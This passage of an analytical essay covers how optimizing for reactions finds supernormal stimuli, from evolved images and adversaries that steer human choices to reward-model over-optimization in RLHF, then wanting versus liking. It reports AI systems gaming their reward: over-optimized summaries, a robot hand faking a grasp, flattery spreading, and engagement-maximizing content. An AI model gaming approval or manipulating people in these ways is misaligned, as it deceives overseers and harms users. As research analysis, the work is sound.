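The goldfish unit was typical. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and in 26 of the 28 layers the evolved pictures generally beat the best photograph for their unit. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks, where the evolved pictures didn't clearly beat even a random sample of photographs. This may be partly because early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which photographs may already contain at close to full strength. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method worked on the early layers of the other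 five networks.

For a given unit, searches from ten different random starts produced visibly different pictures with similar scores, typically within about 10% of each other. In the later layers, a blend of two winning codes usually scored lower than either of them, which suggests that the searches had reached separate peaks. An observer could therefore predict that the search would find a supernormal stimulus without knowing what it would look like.

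These artificial units are an easy test because they don't tire or learn during the search, and overexciting them does no harm. The method had already passed a harder test on living neurons. In 2019 Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaque monkeys to guide the search, and the evolved images drove the neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. In the same year Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo optimized pictures on a computer model of the monkey visual system and showed them to monkeys. The pictures also drove activity at many recording sites beyond its natural range.

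More recent recordings show how much the search's results depend on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches side by side for the same neurons, one with a generator that produces textures and loose patterns and the other with one that produces realistic objects. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second and was scored by the neuron's firing rate. The table gives the share of runs in which firing rose clearly above its starting level.

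| Visual area of the monkey brain | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first stage of visual cortex | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate stage | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1 and V4, the object generator's first pictures excited the neurons more than the texture generator's, but by the end of the search the texture generator's pictures excited them more. The object generator's realistic pictures gave the search a better start but less room to improve. In the later area, the two searches often found the same local detail in different surroundings. For one group of neurons, the texture search ended at a brown curved surface, and the object search ended at a bird on grass with a similar curve in its neck. These success rates measure improvement during a run. They show that the search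 works, but not how often it ends at a supernormal stimulus, because they don't compare its results with the best natural image.

### Predicted and measured responses in people

Researchers seldom have electrodes in a human brain, and a scanner is too slow and expensive for thousands of rounds of search. In most work on people, they therefore scan volunteers who are looking at pictures or films, train a model to predict the scans, and optimize new pictures against the model. A very strong response reported in a study may be the model's prediction or a scanner measurement from a person.

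The largest effects are model predictions. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimized an image for the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds to faces. Their model predicted about four times as much activity for this image as for a portrait photograph (0.34 against 0.08 in the model's units). They call such images adversarial super-stimuli. But they used only one portrait, and no one viewed the optimized image in a scanner, so it may be supernormal only for the model.

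*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by checking its images with a second model that was not used in the search. For most participants and brain regions, the second model also predicted stronger responses to these images than to the best natural ones. This is better evidence, because a trick that works on one model may not work on another, but it is still a prediction.

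Models predict activity less accurately in deeper parts of the brain. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, evolved images to maximize the activity predicted by models of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. They built the models from scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. The models' predictions correlated with the recorded activity at only about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.22 for early visual cortex. The amygdala predictions were better than chance, but so weak that an image maximizing them might have little effect on a real amygdala.

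Measured responses are more modest. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, scanned six people as they looked at generated images and at photographs. For each target region, the photographs were the 40 out of 72,000 that a model predicted would activate it most. Both kinds of image activated their target regions more strongly than average images did. The generated images did no better than the top photographs in the main face and body regions, and did worse in the main word region. They produced stronger responses than the photographs in two neighbouring regions, one for faces and one for bodies, and weaker responses in two others. The generator was the object-producing type, so its limited range may have restricted the search, as it did in the monkeys' V1.

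Researchers also measured responses to optimized images in two later studies. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, found that in each of their first two participants, four of five target regions responded most to the images made for them. The differences were statistically clear in three regions of one person and one region of the other. The comparison images were made for other regions, so the result shows that optimized images can target a chosen region, but not that they produce stronger responses than natural images do. Chen and colleagues showed new participants images made for the amygdala, and the measured activity agreed with the predictions. A search guided by a model can evidently move activity in a human brain in a chosen direction. So far, responses stronger than those to the best natural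 pictures have been measured in only a few regions and a handful of people.

A picture can excite the brain's face area without the person liking it or wanting to see it again, so activity in a brain region isn't the same as approval or engagement.

### An adversary for human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested a learned search on behaviour by building adversaries to steer people's choices. First they recorded people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice, then froze it. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against the first, rewarding it whenever the first network made the choice the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

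In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favor the target by rewarding it more often. Instead, it learned to reward the target when people were likely to pick it, and the other square when they were unlikely to pick that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The 50% used for comparison is the even split one might expect from equal rewards, not a control group's result. *Attractor Inversion*, a follow-up analysis, traces the adversary's influence mainly to how people respond after a choice that brings no reward.

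The second task tested self-control by having people press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and, unlike the first adversary, received no information about what the person was doing. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 with a random order.

The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train a second version to make the two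 players' earnings equal, and it produced a smaller gap than either the random partner or the first version.

None of these adversaries used a supernormal stimulus. The smileys, shapes and repayments were ordinary, and the adversaries chose only their timing or size to steer people. The experiments support a more general form of the second premise, that a search with no psychological theory can find weaknesses in human choice. The effect weakened when the target changed. The first adversary reached 76% against the artificial person but 70% against real people. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm reached 73% against that algorithm but only 58% against the model of people.

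### Conditions for the search to succeed

These cases suggest that a search rewarded by reactions finds supernormal stimuli when the receiver stays fixed during the search, the search space contains the exaggerated stimulus, there are many trials that each take few resources, and the signal has little noise. A search can make up for weakness on one condition with strength on another, so these are not strict requirements. For example, selection on cuckoos had slow trials that each took a lot of resources, but it also had a very long time.

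People only partly satisfy the first condition. Their senses and appetites change little over the years in which a company might study them, but their opinion of a particular product can change in an afternoon. They also get bored, as ten Cate's gull chicks did with the red patch. An optimizer can avoid the problem by training on a frozen model of people, which doesn't change however often the optimizer repeats a trick. Dezfouli's adversaries did this, and so does chatbot training when it uses a reward model. But a frozen model is wrong in places, and a strong search may find its errors instead of people's weaknesses. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push the model into situations unlike any in its training data, where its predictions about people will be poor.

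The second condition holds wherever software can freely generate text, pictures or sound. It holds less well where the optimizer can adjust only a few settings, and then even a search driven entirely by human preference may be harmless. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (2025), sighted volunteers looked at simulations of what a blind person with an implant would see and chose the versions they preferred, and an algorithm used their choices to tune the implant's settings. In the main experiment, 16 of 17 participants preferred the result to the output of two methods that did not adapt to them, and the shapes were generally easier to recognize. Approval led to benefit here because people liked the picture for showing them what was there, and the settings offered few other ways to please them.

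A search that needs thousands of human judgments is impractical with one person but not with a crowd. At the pace of the monkey experiments, XDream's 10,000 pictures would take about 42 minutes to show, but a person who spent one minute judging each of 10,000 chatbot answers would need about 167 hours. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train an adversary directly on people because of the delays and the number of samples required. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) used EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, to guide an image generator. They also ran much of the search on a stand-in model because live recording costs too much on a large scale. An online service with millions of users doesn't have this problem because each user can supply a few trials without noticing.

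Collecting many responses also helps with noise. EEG signals vary so much that the best of nine stand-in models tested by Li and colleagues reached a correlation of only 0.34 with real recordings, and a conservative estimate of the highest possible correlation was 0.39. Clicks and ratings are noisy too, because they depend on mood, time of day and much else. Averaging removes this noise slowly. Suppose two versions of a product differ in their average rating by a tenth of the usual spread between individual ratings. A company needs about 1,600 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the difference is half as large, it needs four times as many. A laboratory would struggle to collect that many ratings, but a large service could do it in a day.

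A search that pools people's reactions in this way finds what works on average, but people differ. In the scans by Gu and colleagues, different people's responses to the same images had correlations between 0 and 0.35 in the three target regions. Finding what provokes the strongest possible reaction in one person would require a long record of that person's reactions, or a model good enough to infer them from other people's.

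## How approval and benefit come apart under selection

A search can find the answer people like most without hurting anyone. The argument's third premise is that approval and benefit diverge among the highest-scoring answers. Whether they do depends on what kinds of mistakes people make when judging, and we can answer much of this question with simple probability.

Suppose a person's approval of an answer is

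approval = benefit + error

where a positive error means that the person likes the answer more than it deserves. The average answer has a benefit of 0, and about 95% of answers lie within 2 units of that. The optimizer can't see benefit. It draws n answers at random and keeps the one with the highest approval, a procedure that developers call best-of-n sampling. A larger n means stronger optimization, so raising it tests the limit reading.

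### Three kinds of error

In the mildest case, benefit and error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. With 100 candidates, the winner's approval averages about 3.5. Benefit and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that, and the winner's benefit averages about 1.8. Selecting directly on benefit would raise that average to 2.5. Selecting on approval therefore loses some benefit, but people still do far better than with a random answer, whose benefit averages 0.

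*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. Benefit's share of the winner's approval is Var(benefit) / (Var(benefit) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance, the square of the typical spread. If errors were three times as spread out as benefits, the share would be a tenth, and the winner out of 100 would have an approval of 7.9 and a benefit of 0.8. When normal errors are this large, most of the approval gained by searching is error, but searching harder still never makes the result worse.

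That changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom produces an error above 10 about once in 1,000 draws, whereas a normal distribution with the same variance does so about once in 250 million. Benefit is still normal and exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so an answer with an approval of 10 is almost always an ordinary answer with a very large error. As n grows, the winner's approval keeps rising while its expected benefit falls back towards the average.

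Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for a wide class of distributions, the expected benefit of answers with approval above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. This holds if error is independent of benefit and has a well-behaved heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than benefit's. They also prove that expected benefit grows without limit as the threshold rises if error is independent of benefit and has a light enough tail, and benefit has no upper limit.

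In the third case, errors are normal again, but one answer in 100 has a cue that raises approval by 6 and lowers benefit by 2. The chance that a pool of n answers includes at least one with the cue is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. If the pool includes such an answer, it nearly always wins, because the cue adds more approval than luck and quality together usually do.

The table shows the winner's average benefit under each kind of error.

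| Candidates compared | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error | Rare harmful cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Only the harmful cue resembles a supernormal stimulus, because it works repeatedly on the same receivers, like the white stripes on the rod shown to gull chicks. With a heavy tail, each winner is a fluke, and the next pool's winner may be overrated for an unrelated reason. The harmful cue is also the only case in which the winner is worse than the average answer. If the average answer is no better than no answer, the winner is worse than no answer, which is the stronger sense in which reaction and benefit can diverge.

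The example assumes that the cue does harm, though. If the cue had left benefit unchanged, the best of 500 would have had a benefit of about 0.8, less than without the cue but still a gain. Probability can show that a search will find such a cue, but not that the cue does harm.

In the last row of the table, benefit recovers somewhat at 10,000 candidates. By then about 100 answers in the pool carry the cue, and the search picks a good one from among them. A cue of fixed size therefore does limited damage. A cue that varies in strength is more dangerous. If one answer in 10,000 carried the cue at double strength, one in a million at triple strength, and so on, the winner's benefit would keep falling as the search grew. The damage from praise therefore depends heavily on whether more of it keeps raising approval, as with loudness but not colour.

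### Errors in the model and errors in people

People's approval is an imperfect guide to benefit, and chatbot training adds a second gap because the reward model's score only imperfectly predicts that approval. Optimizing for the score can exploit either gap. Most published experiments on "over-optimization" concern the reward model's errors.

The best-known demonstration is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between summaries. With moderate optimization, people preferred the smaller model's summaries to those the posters had written 61% of the time. The researchers also optimized against an earlier reward model to varying degrees. As optimization increased, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, even though the predicted score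 kept rising.

One over-optimized summary turned a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge into a misspelt rant with three question marks in a row and a plea of "pls halp". Summaries of posts about flatmates, jobs and girlfriends had much the same style. The search had evidently found a cue that worked on the reward model but not on people, who disliked the summaries. A supernormal stimulus for people would be a summary they preferred even though it served them worse. This experiment could not have detected one because it used human preference to measure quality.

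Gao and colleagues measured the effect more precisely. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized against the imitations, the large model's score, which stood for the truth, rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

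where d measures how far the search has moved from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues fitted this form to searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error can't produce that fall. Heavy-tailed error could, but Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two publicly available reward models and found scores that were mostly close to normal. They also searched directly for extreme scores and found none large enough to matter, though they could not search every possible text. They suspect that the error depends on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could happen when longer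 answers are usually better in the training data. A reward model may then learn that longer is always better, and the search pushes length past the point where it helps. Length then works like the harmful cue, except that it acts on a model.

Kwa and colleagues also show that selection can fail without any heavy tail when error depends on an answer's true benefit. In their example, error is large for middling answers and zero for very good and very bad ones, so middling answers get the highest scores. They report that the winner's benefit approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. Working through the example gives a limit of 1 instead, but the benefit is still bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of it.

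Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an over-optimized model earns higher scores on new requests as well as old ones, but the score doesn't quite measure the intended goal. The textbook calls this problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That fairly summarizes experience but is too strong as theory, since Kwa and colleagues show that optimizing an imperfect score can keep delivering gains when the error is light-tailed and independent.

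Recent work has asked how much data a longer search requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a model with normally distributed quality, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality, M is the number of human comparisons, p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, and K is the allowed distance from the starting model. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so searching ten times as many candidates requires roughly ten times as many comparisons. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

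They tested the prediction by using a large reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its choices. As predicted, the best true score reached grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes over-optimization as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows it, but the gains shrink each round. Retraining makes sense for errors like "pls halp", because people see the strange answers and mark them down. It would not remove a cue that sways the raters themselves. If raters prefer the reply that admires the café plan, they will still prefer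 it in fresh ratings, and a more accurate reward model will predict that preference more reliably.

This literature contains some evidence that people make errors when they rate outputs. Stiennon and colleagues report that in earlier work on summaries, the hired raters judged the model's output to be good, while the researchers judged it fairly poor. In their own work, they trained the raters and checked their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%, slightly above the researchers' agreement with one another. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In both cases people approved of something that didn't deserve it, but neither case depended on an exaggerated cue. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

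### The penalty for straying

Developers usually restrain the search by charging the model for moving away from its starting point. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the reward for an answer is

score − β log(new probability / starting probability)

where the probabilities are how likely the trained model and the starting model are to give that answer. An answer that has become ten times as likely costs 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has strayed. By the same measure, choosing the best of 100 answers moves 3.6 units from the starting model, and choosing the best of 10,000 moves 8.2.

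Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing into a single style of answer, and it keeps answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its predictions are most reliable.

Under the penalty, the best strategy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the third case, 1% of the starting model's answers carry the harmful cue. If the score equals human approval exactly, a strong penalty of β = 3 lets the cue spread to 7% of answers, and average benefit rises by about 0.2. With a weaker penalty of β = 1, the cue spreads to 80% of answers, and average benefit falls to about −0.6. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so stopping the search before the rare cue takes over also gives up some real improvement.

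This matches what Gao and colleagues observed. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as ending training sooner, and it didn't raise the true score a model could reach at a given distance. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

A penalty of this kind protects best against cues that the starting model rarely produces. Putting a cue into every answer adds 4.6 units of divergence if one answer in 100 already has it, but only 1.1 if one in three does. If the starting model has learned from human writing to flatter often, the penalty does little to stop training from spreading flattery to every answer.

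The penalty for straying from the starting model can fail completely if that model's scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that some strategy then reaches an average score as high as one likes while straying as little as one likes. It does this by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A model that gives answers scoring above 1,000 once in 100 replies raises its average score by about 15 and strays by only 0.15 units. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 replies, it raises its average by about as much and strays by only 0.0003. Nearly all its replies are the same as before, so people get almost no benefit from the higher average. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such strategies, and it doesn't apply if developers cap the score.

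How far a model can safely drift from its starting point is also hard to predict. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares ordinary training, which penalizes this drift, with a method that doesn't. With a well-tuned penalty, training was stable and the model stayed close to its starting point. Without the penalty, models of three sizes drifted away, and the middle-sized one over-optimized severely at distances where the smallest and largest did not immediately collapse.

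### The dispute over generated faces

This suggests that a learned standard is safe under weak search but doubtful under strong search. A well-known dispute about pictures of faces also depends on the difference between weak and strong search.

Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If someone specified everything people care about except boredom, an optimizer might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could call faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs of people almost always produce ordinary faces, noses included. People leave out boredom when they write down values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. A system that learns from many examples may make only small errors,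 which need not be disastrous.

Critics answered that a face generator samples from the range of typical faces rather than making an image as face-like as possible. A fairer test would search for the image that scores highest on a system that rates how face-like images are, and they expected that image to look nothing like a person. Results from such searches support them, since the image that most strongly activated XDream's goldfish detector was not a photograph of a goldfish.

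Grace's defenders objected that nobody makes faces that way. Modern generators combine a sense of what is typical with a push towards what the user asked for, and more computing power improves the pictures. The critics replied that people only want typical faces from a face generator, but someone who asks for an excellent essay or a new plan wants something better than typical. A sense of what is typical protects a system less the further it must go beyond its examples.

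Both sides are right about the procedure they have in mind, and best-of-n sampling moves from one procedure to the other as n increases. At n = 1 the system only samples, so a harmful cue found in 1% of answers appears 1% of the time. At n = 500 it comes close to maximizing, and the selected answer nearly always contains the cue. RLHF with a penalty lies in between, and a stronger penalty keeps it closer to sampling. Grace's argument therefore gives good grounds for trusting a lightly optimized chatbot, but weaker grounds for trusting a heavily optimized one.

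Faces also make the problem look easier than it is, because people are excellent judges of them. Anyone can see that a face made of green goo is wrong and give it a low rating, which helps correct the model in the next round of training. People are much worse at judging whether a business plan will work. If a chatbot's praise misleads a rater into thinking a bad plan is good, that rater can't be relied on to catch the error.

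## Wanting, liking and endorsing

In the calculations about best-of-n sampling, benefit was a given number. Nobody can look up that number for a real person, and the café owner might reasonably ask who gets to decide that the admiring reply served her badly. Critics who say that a slot machine or a feed exploits a quirk of human motivation face the same problem. They imply that people's reactions to the product are no longer a reliable guide to what is good for them, and testing that requires some account of both the reactions and the good. Research on reward supplies part of that account by showing that the drive to get something can separate from the pleasure of having it.

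### Rats that enjoyed sugar but would not eat

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Researchers could test this by watching facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Researchers can therefore drip sugar water into a rat's mouth and judge from its face whether it likes the taste, without the rat having to do anything to get the sugar water.

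*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward on their own, yet they reacted to sugar water with normal signs of pleasure. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats seek and eat more food without appearing to enjoy it more.

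Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting, a pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Wanting is often triggered by a cue, such as a smell, and can influence people who haven't decided that they want anything. It can even attach to something painful. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. But when researchers stimulated part of the amygdala each time a rat met the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The rod would therefore score highly on a measure that counted touches, even though touching it was painful.

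Wanting can exceed liking in people too. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients also crave their medication, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

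In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. People can therefore come to want something too much while still enjoying it, so their enjoyment doesn't show that the wanting is harmless.

### What is less certain in people

Wanting and liking have proved hard to assign to separate brain chemicals in humans. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then had them squeeze a hand grip to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. People on either blocker squeezed 6–8% less hard for the milk than people on the placebo, but they didn't rate their wanting or liking of the rewards any differently.

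In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021), 116 people rated everyday items such as candles and batteries after taking an opioid blocker, a dopamine blocker or a placebo. Average wanting was 4.5 out of 10 with the opioid blocker and 4.9 with the placebo, while liking was the same with both. The dopamine blocker had no clear effect on either rating. *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, 2019), however, reports that a drug that raises dopamine increased both people's pleasure in music and their motivation for it, and that a dopamine blocker reduced both.

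Measurement may be part of the problem. A rat shows wanting by approaching food, whereas a person in a scanner gives a numerical rating, and *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* cautions that such judgements are not fully equivalent to wanting and liking in animals. The chemistry is therefore unsettled, but the argument about optimizers needs only the separation between wanting and liking, which has better support. The blockers changed effort but not reported pleasure in the grip experiment, and they changed wanting but not liking in the experiment with everyday items.

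### Endorsement, and what common signals pick up

People can want and like something and still wish they had less of it. A man may crave and enjoy a third glass of wine most evenings but decide, after reading his doctor's advice and thinking it over, that one glass would be better. Reflective endorsement is a person's favourable judgement of their own use of a thing, given time and the relevant facts. People can also endorse something without wanting or liking it, such as going to the dentist.

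Companies seldom measure wanting, liking or endorsement directly. They collect signals that mix them.

| Signal | Mainly reflects | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Wanting | Curiosity, a misleading headline, a slip of the thumb |
| Immediate rating | Liking | The person doesn't yet know the consequences |
| Delayed rating | Endorsement, if the person has the facts | Mood, faulty memory, no knowledge of the alternative |
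| Renewed subscription | Any of the three | Automatic renewal, difficult cancellation |

Inferring wanting from clicks is circular. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* argues that laboratory tasks in which people work for a reward have the same problem, because they confound the motive with the behaviour that researchers want it to explain. If someone clicks a button because it was in the way, a company that equates clicks with wanting will record a desire the person never had.

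Asking people how much they enjoy something brings its own errors, which depend on when they are asked. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) gave people a dopamine-raising drug while they imagined pleasant future events. Afterwards they expected more pleasure from those events, so a forecast of enjoyment may partly reflect wanting. Judgements about the past can understate pleasure. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of lost pleasure in mental illness, patients with depression or schizophrenia report normal enjoyment while tasting something, but less pleasure than other people when they look back or ahead. A low rating given a month after using a product might therefore reflect how people remember it rather than how much they enjoyed it.

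RLHF relies mostly on immediate judgements, often by raters who will never act on the answer. The café owner could give a better-informed rating in the summer, after the tax bill. Even then, she wouldn't know about the other reply unless someone showed it to her.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Many online services assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a service to a party host who refills the bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

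Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. The user watches a series of items, such as short videos. After each one, there is a chance p that impulse carries the user straight on to the next. They call p moreishness. If impulse doesn't act, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a chance q that the reflective self still has an appetite for more. While that appetite lasts, an item is worth v on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. The time spent on any item would have been worth W elsewhere. On average, then,

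session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the extra items consumed on impulse. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't visit.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | Items wanted | Items added by impulse | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
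| Not moreish (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit (p = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but holds interest longer | 15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that sees only session length cannot tell the users in the last two rows apart, though one gains nothing and the other gains more than anyone else in the table. If the company can vary only moreishness, it gets the longest sessions by raising p until the user's benefit is exactly zero. If it raises p slightly further, the user quits abruptly, after session lengths had long seemed to show growing satisfaction.

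Moreishness can also come with quality. If v = 1.5 + p, benefit climbs from 5 to about 9.7 at p = 0.68, where sessions last about 12 items, then falls to zero at p = 0.93, where they last about 24. A company pursuing engagement therefore helps its users until p reaches 0.68, and after that reduces their benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It is either more moreish, or it keeps people interested longer while giving them less per item, like a string of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also prove that engagement is a fair proxy for benefit if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. These results describe an idealized user, but they give specific conditions for testing the conditional reading of "reliably".

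In this model the user can lose all the benefit of a service but cannot, on average, end up worse off than without it, so reaction and benefit diverge only in the weaker sense. This depends on two assumptions, that users know on average what a visit will bring them and that impulse prolongs visits but never starts them. If either is false, users can end up worse off on average. Someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects a benefit of 4 and gets −4, and someone who opens an app without thinking bypasses the reflective self. The first assumption matters most, and it was at issue when readers argued under Yudkowsky's post about whether people underestimate their own weakness.

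### A world of attractive cells that satisfy slowly

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates people who make this kind of mistake. A software agent wanders over a grid looking for cells that meet its five needs, which it must satisfy in the order given by the psychologist Abraham Maslow: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-fulfilment. Each cell has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the agent, and a rate at which it meets the need. The agent remembers the cells it has found and returns to the most salient one, staying until the need is fully met or a more basic need becomes urgent.

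In a supportive world, the more salient cells meet needs faster. Lehman then added cells that were highly salient but met the need for belonging slowly. Agents preferred these cells, spent longer on them, and had less time for esteem and self-fulfilment before they had to deal with hunger or danger again. They met fewer needs on average, and did worse the more slowly the new cells met the need for belonging.

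Lehman also let an evolutionary search adjust the number, salience and speed of the belonging cells. When the search maximized engagement, the number of needs met also rose for a while. Then the search settled on many attractive cells that satisfied the need slowly, and the agents did worse. When the search maximized the number of needs met, it also settled on highly attractive cells, but these satisfied the need quickly.

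The simulation is weak evidence about people, because Lehman built the result into the agents, which never learn that a cell disappoints them. But it does separate two properties that critics of technology often treat as one. Both searches produced strong attraction, but the agents were harmed only where attraction no longer matched satisfaction.

### A definition with three conditions

One can now say more exactly what the charge of exploitation means. A product exploits a motivational quirk in a person when:

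1. a cue in the product raises the person's response above what it would be without the cue;
2. the rise does not track benefit, so the cue would work about as well if the benefit were missing; and
3. the person would not endorse the rise if they knew how it came about and what it cost them.

The definition doesn't require a supernormal stimulus. The adversary that steered people's choices by timing ordinary smiley faces could meet all three conditions if the steering left them worse off. Conversely, a smoke alarm is a supernormal stimulus, but installing one doesn't exploit the people it wakes.

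Heavy use and dependence are not enough either. Some people wear glasses from morning to night and can barely cross a road without them, but they would take them off within a minute if an optician replaced the lenses with plain glass. Their use depends almost entirely on whether the glasses help them see.

A chapter that ends on a cliffhanger keeps people reading even when the book is poor, so the cue works without the benefit of a good book. Most readers still endorse this effect, because they bought the novel hoping they wouldn't be able to put it down. A surgeon who is still reading at three in the morning before an operation may not, so endorsement depends on the person and the occasion as well as the book.

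People's verdicts on opioid painkillers vary even more. Robinson and Berridge note that under 4% of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain go on to develop problematic use. Most patients get pain relief from the pills and stop taking them when the pain ends. In a small minority, cues such as the sight of the bottle can trigger a craving that now has little to do with pain and that the patient would gladly lose. A manufacturer that looked only at pills sold would count both groups as satisfied.

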